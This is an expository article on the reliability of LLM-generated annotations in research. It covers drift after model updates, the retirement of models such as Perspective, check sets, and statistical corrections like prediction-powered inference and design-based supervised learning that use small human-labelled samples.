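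An update can also make a model more lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000. All five version changes in the study shifted the average grade. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 45 points higher than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 then graded 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen grades fall sharply even if its students' writing had not changed.

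Drift caused by a model update can easily look like a trend in a rare class. Suppose a project labels new posts every month, 1% of the posts are true cases, and the labeller finds 90% of the true cases and wrongly flags 2% of the other posts. It then flags 2.9% of all posts. If an update raises the false-alarm rate from 2% to 4%, it will flag 4.9%. The number of flagged posts rises by more than two thirds, although only the model has changed.

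### When the model is withdrawn

Once a provider switches off a commercial model, researchers can't use it to label data again. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, point out that this is a new problem for research, because "the annotator itself can be retired". A team can train new people with the old guidelines, but it can't rebuild the model. Cheng and colleagues use the term "robust reproducibility" for the ability to reproduce annotation results after the original model is no longer available.

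Models are often retired quickly. OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" once it has announced a retirement date and "shutdown" once the model stops accepting requests. Its 2026 email to developers, posted online as *Deprecation notice*, gave three to six months' warning for a group of older models, including several dated versions of GPT-4o due to shut down on July 23. Peer review can easily take longer than that. The August 2025 versions of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano are due to follow in December 2026, according to the technology company Private DevOps. After that, requests for those exact versions will return an error.

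A model can be retired partway through a study. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had graded the Brazilian essays but before it could grade a second set in English, so the study has no English results for that model.

The most disruptive closure of 2026 is Perspective's, which raises the same problem even though Perspective isn't an LLM. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs it, stopped accepting new access requests in February and won't help users move to another tool. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will stay active until December 31, 2026.

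Perspective was free, fast and available in 18 languages, and many researchers came to depend on it. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussions, 61 to test language models, and 29 to remove toxic text from training data. Once it closes, nobody will be able to recompute or check those scores.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. These scores preserve a good deal of evidence, but only about those texts. Researchers won't be able to extend an old series with new comments, or test how editing a comment changes its score, as Yue and Vance did with Haiku.

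### What a project can preserve

Saving every label, along with the model's full response, is the cheapest way to let anyone repeat the analysis exactly, even after the model is no longer available. But saved labels can't show whether another run would produce the same labels, and they don't help with labelling new data.

A project should also record the exact model version, the full prompt, the temperature, the date, the software, and the rule for turning responses into labels. This lets others repeat the procedure for as long as the model exists. Fang and colleagues warn that old versions can be hard to recover even when a project has recorded everything.

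Open-weight models remain usable after their providers retire them, because anyone can download and keep the files. Cheng and colleagues tested open and closed models on nine tasks from management research. Whenever a closed model did best, its lead over at least one open model was not statistically detectable. An open model is therefore a reasonable backup, but its labels could still differ from the closed model's, because two equally accurate models can make different mistakes. Samples of 100 to 200 documents, which Cheng and colleagues consider typical, can also miss a difference of several percentage points in performance.

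Even a downloaded model can give different labels if the settings, prompt wording or computing environment change. A model that is never updated also won't learn new slang, so it will slowly get worse at detecting hate speech. Hartmann and colleagues accept that Perspective needed retraining because slurs and coded language change, but they object to the lack of records. A long-running project may therefore have to update its model and then measure how much the labels change.

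### Fixed check sets

Imran and Zaman propose measuring drift with a fixed check set of 50 to 100 items. At least two experts label the items, and their agreement must reach a kappa of at least 0.6. Whenever the model, prompt or settings change, the project team runs the labeller on the set again and checks whether its agreement with the experts, or how often it uses each label, has changed.

Comparing the old and new versions on the same small sample can work well when an update affects most items. In Sunkavalli's study, grading the same 20 essays with both versions would have detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points out of 1,000, took about 100 essays.

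A small random check set doesn't work for rare cases. At 1% prevalence, a set of 100 items contains one true case on average, and 37% of such sets contain none. With 50 items, 61% contain none.

Suppose an update cuts a labeller's recall from 90% to 45%. In a million items at 1% prevalence, the labeller would miss another 4,500 true cases. But a check set of 100 items would have only a 36% chance of containing even one of these newly missed cases. The project would probably ignore a single changed label anyway, because two or three labels in 100 would change by chance if the labeller varied as much as Haiku did. A doubling of the false-alarm rate from 2% to 4% would be almost as hard to notice, because it would add only two false alarms to the check set.

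A check set for rare cases therefore needs many true cases. With 100, the fall in recall would be obvious. Enrichment can find them with less labelling than random sampling, but a set made up of cases the old model found can't show whether the new model is better at finding the ones the old model missed.

A project that has saved its labels can also run the new version on 10,000 old items, which would cost about $30 at $0.003 each. In the same example, the old version would have flagged 90 true cases and 198 ordinary items, and the new version would no longer flag 45 of those true cases. People would need to check only the items whose label had changed. Comparing the labels measures drift rather than accuracy, since both versions may miss the same cases.

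### Repeatable labels and correct ones

A labeller can give the same labels every time and still be wrong. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest agreement between runs in the study by Hida and colleagues, but on one of the two reviews it labelled 66.8% of the papers correctly, less than the 67.6% it would have scored by rejecting every paper. Haiku changed few labels in its second run, but both runs showed the false rise in toxicity with reply depth.

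Averaging repeated runs removes the random part of a model's error but leaves its bias. Most of the models in Sunkavalli's study needed only one run per essay to give stable grades. But on three of four sets of English essays, even the best model matched a trained human rater's grades less closely than a second trained rater did.

People are often less consistent than models. Across 36,464 ICLR submissions, Guo found a correlation of 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two. When the same version of Opus ranked papers twice, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.87 or 0.94. In *Beyond frequency measures* (2026), experts and LLMs judged how the meaning of scientific terms had changed, and the experts agreed with each other no more than with the models.

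People also change their answers. In *When Models Disagree* (2026), one person and four LLMs described the main point of each of 40 public comments on a proposed regulation, then saw each other's answers. The person revised 21 answers, and two of the models revised 17 each. Some of these revisions were probably improvements, so the counts don't measure inconsistency alone, and the study included only one person.

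People's inconsistency is easier to average out, however, because different people tend to make different mistakes. The two trained raters of the English essays often disagreed about individual essays, but their average grades differed by 1% of the scale or less. Among 11 models, the gap between the highest and lowest average grades was 15% to 33% of the scale, so replacing one model with another could have moved the average by up to a third of the scale.

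## What a small human-labelled sample can repair

When an LLM does all the labelling, researchers can't tell how far its errors have shifted their results. If people also label a random sample of the dataset, often a few hundred items, researchers can use the differences between the human and LLM labels to correct the result for the whole dataset. This works even for structured errors, because researchers can estimate from the sample how much those errors change the rate, comparison or trend they are studying.

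### Correcting a rate

Suppose an LLM labels a million posts and flags 5% of them. People then label 1,000 randomly chosen posts:

| | LLM flags | LLM doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True case | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Not a case | 25 | 945 | 970 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a correction for this situation, which adapts a method from survey statistics:

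corrected rate = LLM's rate on all items + average of (human label − LLM label) on the sample

A label is 1 for a case and 0 for anything else. The five missed cases each add 1 to the sum of the differences and the 25 false alarms each subtract 1, so the average difference is −20 / 1,000, or −2 percentage points. The corrected rate is 5% − 2% = 3%. If n is the number of human-labelled items and N the number of other items, the 95% margin of error is:

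1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the LLM's labels / N)

This gives 3% plus or minus 1.07 points. The human labels alone give 3% plus or minus 1.06 points, so the LLM's million labels don't make the estimate more precise. The sample contains 30 LLM errors and 30 true cases, so the LLM's error rate is as hard to estimate as the rate of true cases.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the LLM's labels a weight, λ:

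corrected rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (LLM's rate on all items − LLM's rate in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original correction, and with λ = 0 it ignores the LLM. The best weight for a rate is:

λ = covariance of the human and LLM labels / ((1 + n/N) × variance of the LLM's labels)

Here the covariance is 0.0235 and the variance 0.0475, so λ is about 0.49. If the LLM had flagged 6% of the sample instead of 5%, the sample would probably contain too many true cases, and the formula would lower the human rate by 0.49 percentage points.

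| Estimate | Rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| LLM labels alone | 5% | 0.04 points |
| Human labels alone | 3% | 1.06 points |
| Correction with full weight | 3% | 1.07 points |
| Correction with a weight of 0.49 | 3% | 0.82 points |

The LLM's labels alone give a very precise wrong answer. With the best weight, they replace about 665 human labels, because getting the same margin without the LLM would take about 1,665 human-labelled posts. At Hartmann's crowd price, those 665 labels would cost about $620. Having the LLM label a million posts at $0.003 each would cost $3,000, but estimating only this one rate doesn't require that many. With 10,000 LLM-labelled posts, which would cost about $30, the margin would be 0.84 points.

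The gain depends on the correlation between the human and LLM labels, which for yes-or-no labels is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) described earlier. If there are many more LLM labels than human ones, each human label is worth 1 / (1 − MCC²) human labels used alone. That is 1.7 for the MCC of 0.63 in this example, and 5.3 for an MCC of 0.9. When Claude Haiku flagged as many news comments as the human raters did, the correlation was only about 0.31, so adding its labels would be equivalent to having about 11% more human labels.

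Tests on real data show the same pattern. In *PPI++*, a classifier recognised spiral galaxies in 1.36 million images so accurately that the correction gave much narrower intervals than human labels alone, with or without the weight. For deforestation in 1,596 areas of the Amazon, the correction without the weight did worse than the reference labels alone once most areas had a reference label, while the weighted correction did better than both.

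### Correcting with error rates

An older method corrects the LLM's rate with its recall and false-alarm rate:

corrected rate = (LLM's rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* describes how the company used this method to estimate what share of its poor job recommendations engineers could fix with information the system could already represent. An LLM classified about 4,000 records and put the share at 56.4%. People checked about 100 records and found that the LLM had a recall of 73.5% and a false-alarm rate of 22.2%. Correcting for these error rates raised the estimate to 66.6%, with a 95% interval from 47.9% to 85.3%.

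That interval is plus or minus about 19 points. At the same rate, 100 randomly chosen human labels alone would have a margin of about 9 points. The error-rate method is less precise here because it uses the human labels only to estimate the LLM's errors and ignores the rate among those labels. It makes more sense when the checked items come from a collection with a different prevalence, because their rate is then a poor estimate of the dataset's rate.

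The method is also unstable when the LLM is poor at telling cases from other items, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Correcting a trend with overall error rates can also enlarge the effect of structured errors, as it did with Haiku's false rise in toxicity.

### Correcting comparisons and trends

Researchers often relate labels to other variables, such as the author's party or the date. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which automated labels with 90% accuracy distorted such an analysis so much that its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

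Their solution is design-based supervised learning (DSL). After the LLM has labelled every document, the researchers give each document a known chance of being chosen for human labelling. They then train a model on the human-labelled documents to predict the human label from the LLM's label and other information, such as the author's party. Each document's prediction comes from a model trained without that document. Finally, the researchers calculate a corrected label for every document and use these in the analysis:

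corrected label = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

Here g is the prediction, π is the chance of being chosen, R is 1 for chosen documents and 0 for the rest, and Y is the human label.

Suppose the prediction for a document is 0.3 and the chance that people will label it is 10%. If they don't label it, it keeps the value 0.3. If they label it as a case, its corrected label is 0.3 + 10 × 0.7 = 7.3. If they label it as not a case, the corrected label is 0.3 − 10 × 0.3 = −2.7. A value of 7.3 means nothing for a single document, but the values are right on average. For a true case, the average is 90% × 0.3 + 10% × 7.3 = 1, and for any other document it is 90% × 0.3 + 10% × (−2.7) = 0.

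This holds however bad the LLM's labels or the predictions are. Better ones only make the result more precise. But every document must have a chance above zero of being chosen for human labelling, and the researchers must know that chance. Having people check only the items on which the LLM reports low confidence breaks this rule, because nobody would see its confident mistakes.

### Where to spend the human labels

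The chances don't have to be equal, which is very useful for rare cases. In the earlier example of a million items with 1% prevalence, the LLM flags 28,800 items, of which 9,000 are true cases. The 971,200 items it doesn't flag include the 1,000 true cases it misses. The table shows what a project could expect from 1,000 human labels.

| How people use the 1,000 labels | Flagged items checked | Unflagged items checked | Expected result |
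|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, human labels alone | about 29 | about 971 | 1% ± 0.62 points |
| Random sample, weighted correction | about 29 | about 971 | 1% ± 0.53 points |
| Best split | 300 | 700 | 1% ± 0.28 points |
| Flagged items only | 1,000 | 0 | 0.9% ± 0.08 points |

Checking only flagged items gives the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the true rate of 1% because the sample contains no information about missed cases. A simple random sample includes too few flagged items to measure precision well. The best split makes a flagged item about 14 times as likely to be checked as an unflagged one, but most of the labels still go to unflagged items because there are so many of them.

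Even the best split gives an unreliable estimate with only 1,000 labels. About half of all samples of 700 unflagged items would contain no missed cases, and the estimate would then usually be too low and its margin of error too small. A single missed case in the sample would represent about 1,400 missed cases in the dataset. More labels would help, as would knowing which unflagged items are the most doubtful.

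Yue and Vance derive a general rule for choosing which items people should label. If all human labels cost the same, an item's probability of being selected should be proportional to its weight in the result times √(p × (1 − p)), where p is its probability of being a true case. In a simple rate, all items have the same weight, so an item with a one in a thousand chance of being a case should be selected about a sixteenth as often as one with even odds. In a trend, items at the extremes have more weight, such as comments far from the average depth when measuring toxicity by reply depth.

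Threadsafe, their method for finding out whether toxicity really rises in a conversation, applies this rule in five steps:

1. The LLM being tested and several cheap classifiers score every comment.
2. People label a first sample, a tenth of the total budget, spread over different scores and reply depths.
3. A small model learns to predict the human label from the scores and the comment's place in the conversation.
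4. People label four more batches, chosen by the rule above, and the model learns from each batch before the next. A uniform random draw supplies at least a tenth of each batch, so the model can't rule out any comment that it is wrongly sure about.
5. A program adds up the model's predictions for all comments and corrects the total with the human labels, giving more weight to comments that had a smaller chance of being chosen.

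Yue and Vance tested this on seven sets of comments that already had human labels. They hid the labels, let each method select a limited number to reveal (its budget), and checked how often its 95% intervals contained the result calculated from all the labels. They ran 500 simulated audits for each combination of method, budget and tested labeller.

| Method | Intervals containing the true value, 250 labels | Worst case, 250 labels | Width of Threadsafe's interval relative to this method's, 1,000 to 8,000 labels |
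|---|---|---|---|
| Threadsafe | 94.9% | 92% | 1 |
| DSL | 93.1% | 79% | 0.75 |
| PPI++ | 89.1% | 55% | 0.63 |
| Random human labels alone | 90.3% | 59% | 0.51 |

Threadsafe's intervals were therefore reliable from 250 labels on. At the larger budgets they were 25% narrower than DSL's, and DSL would need about 78% more labels to match them. Both methods used the same prediction model in this test, so the difference comes from the choice of comments to label. The widths are for trends with reply depth and discussion size, which a few comments can strongly affect, so the advantage may be smaller for a simple rate. Yue and Vance also chose Threadsafe's settings on the same collections of comments they used to test it. But about half of the final tests used labellers not used in its development, and its intervals were just as reliable there.

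A common shortcut uses the human sample to estimate what share of comments at each LLM score are toxic, then applies those shares to the whole dataset. Its intervals contained the true value only 21% of the time with 250 labels and 5% with 8,000. The shortcut ignores that two comments with the same score may differ in how likely they are to be toxic, depending on where they sit in a thread. Adding labels narrowed the intervals but did not correct this error.

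For the news comments, a typical Threadsafe interval for the trend with reply depth was ±1.34 points per level with 250 labels, ±0.54 with 1,000 and ±0.16 with 8,000. So about 1,000 labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93 points, but even 8,000 are too few to distinguish the human labels' fall of 0.12 points from no trend.

### Do corrected results lead to better conclusions?

In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025), Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues compared DSL with prediction-powered inference on product reviews, news, biographies and German posts. Four models, ranging from the small BERT to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, labelled the texts. The researchers then estimated how each label related to four other features of the text, and measured how close each method's estimates came to those from expert labels for the whole dataset.

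On average, both corrections came closer than the same number of expert labels used alone, and DSL usually came closest. But on the misinformation dataset, DSL did worse than expert labels alone at every sample size. The researchers ruled out several technical faults but couldn't find the reason, and agreement between the LLM and the experts didn't predict the problem. Both corrections became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels, so the comparison starts at 200.

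Baumann and colleagues tested whether such corrections prevent LLM hacking, the wrong conclusions described in the previous section. They chose items for human labelling at random, by the LLM's low confidence, or with a program that predicts where the LLM is wrong. They then used the human labels alone, mixed them with the LLM's labels, or based a correction on them. When a remedy involved LLM labels, they chose the model at random, always used GPT-4o, or used the model that did best on the human sample. They tested the resulting 21 remedies with 25 to 1,000 human labels.

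With 100 human labels and no LLM, about 10% of the hypotheses without a real difference produced a false positive. Mixing human and LLM labels without a correction gave a false positive rate of 30% to 40%, about the same as using the LLM alone. This is unsurprising, because 100 human labels replace only 1% of the labels in a dataset of 10,000.

Corrections greatly reduced the false positives. The best correction was confidence-driven inference, which has people label more of the items where the LLM is likely to be wrong and then adjusts for the items' unequal chances of being selected. With only 100 human labels, it reduced the false positive rate to the 5% that the statistical test is meant to allow. But corrected results missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than uncorrected mixtures. Much of this loss is unavoidable, because a test that finds a difference in a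 third of the cases where there is none will also find many of the real ones.

Baumann and colleagues suggest using uncorrected mixtures when missing a real effect is the greater danger, as in a replication study. This seems risky, because a replication with a false-positive rate above 30% would confirm many findings that aren't real. Choosing the LLM that did best on the human sample lowered the overall risk of a wrong conclusion by only about four points compared with always using GPT-4o.

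Most surprisingly, 1,000 human labels used alone had a lower overall risk, about 20%, than any method that also used LLM labels. In theory, a correction with the best weight should never do worse than human labels alone, but that guarantee holds only for large samples, and a project has to estimate the weight from the same few labels. Baumann and colleagues also split tasks with up to 48 classes into yes-or-no questions, so many of their classes must have been rare, and 100 labels may have contained only one or two cases of a rare class. They counted right and wrong conclusions, whereas Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured how far the estimates were from the truth. A method can make the typical estimate more accurate and still leave many estimates on the wrong side of a significance threshold. A project with a few hundred human labels should therefore report its results both with and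 without the LLM labels.

### What a correction can't reach

All these methods correct an estimate without correcting the individual labels. In the million-item example, the corrected rate may be right, but the dataset still contains nearly all of its 19,800 false alarms and 1,000 missed cases, because people have looked at only 1,000 items. The correction is therefore of almost no help to a moderator who wants to find harmful posts or a team that wants to train a classifier on the LLM's labels, although the team can add the human labels to the training set or use them to improve the prompt.

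The simple correction assumes that the LLM's labels don't depend on the human sample. If a team rewrites its prompt until the LLM does well on those 1,000 items, the LLM will probably make more mistakes on the rest of the dataset than on the sample, and the correction will be too small. The team should use one set of human labels to improve the prompt and another to correct the result.

A correction also can't account for items outside the pool that the human sample comes from, such as posts that a keyword search missed. But a project can keep items in the pool even when the LLM gave them no label. The correction works with any LLM label, however poor, so the project can count refusals and discarded items as "No" and use the human sample to estimate how often that is wrong.

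In the earlier example of coverage bias, an LLM correctly labelled 9,500 of 10,000 posts and refused the other 500, a fifth of which were true cases. Counting the refusals as "No" gives a rate of 1.9%. A random sample of 1,000 posts would contain about 50 of the refused ones, including about ten true cases, and the correction would raise the rate by one point to the true 2.9%. Having people label all 500 refused posts instead would remove the error completely. The same approach works for a pre-screening filter, as long as the project stores what the filter discards and people check some of it.

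New data need a new human-labelled sample. A model update also requires one, because the existing correction is based on the old version's errors. Checking 1,000 items every month at Hartmann's crowd price would cost about $933 each time, which could easily exceed the cost of the LLM labelling.

### When human labels are missing or wrong

Sometimes nobody can label the sample. The conversations in the study of Claude users were private, and some languages have very few trained annotators. When human labelling is impossible, Baumann and colleagues advise using the most capable model available, trying several models and prompts, and reporting the whole range of results. This shows how much the result depends on the choice of model, but it won't reveal a bias that the models share, such as the one against "you".

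Still, a correction needs far fewer human labels than a whole dataset does. A specialist who takes a minute per item can label 250 items in just over four hours, which is often affordable for projects that can't pay people to label everything.

A stronger objection is that human labels contain errors too, and a correction based on them carries those errors into the result. Suppose that 3% of posts are true cases, and people also wrongly mark 1% of the other posts as cases. The corrected rate will be close to 4%, even if the LLM labelled every post correctly. This may well happen in practice. For the rare types of bioassay described earlier, the LLMs seem to have been right more often than the reference labels, so a correction based on those labels would have made the results worse.

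Checking the human labels carefully can reduce this problem. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, use experts to do this. In their simulations, an LLM-like classifier scores 50,000 items, two ordinary labellers each label a random 10% of them, and an expert decides the correct labels for a quarter of that sample, or a tenth in the hardest version. The method uses the expert's decisions to correct the ordinary labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the classifier's labels.

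When the ordinary labels contained useful information, the typical error was 10% to 17% lower than with the expert's decisions alone. An expert would have to label about 23% to 45% more items to achieve the same improvement. The expert can concentrate on items where the two labellers disagree, but must also check some where they agree, because otherwise the method can't correct mistakes that both labellers make.

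A subjective label may have no correct answer beyond what a chosen group of people would say. Chew and Williams define the truth as the label their expert procedure would produce. The choice of procedure can change the result considerably. In the news comments, Yue and Vance found that replies to toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as replies to other comments when they used the majority label from all raters, but only 1.63 times when they used one rater per comment.
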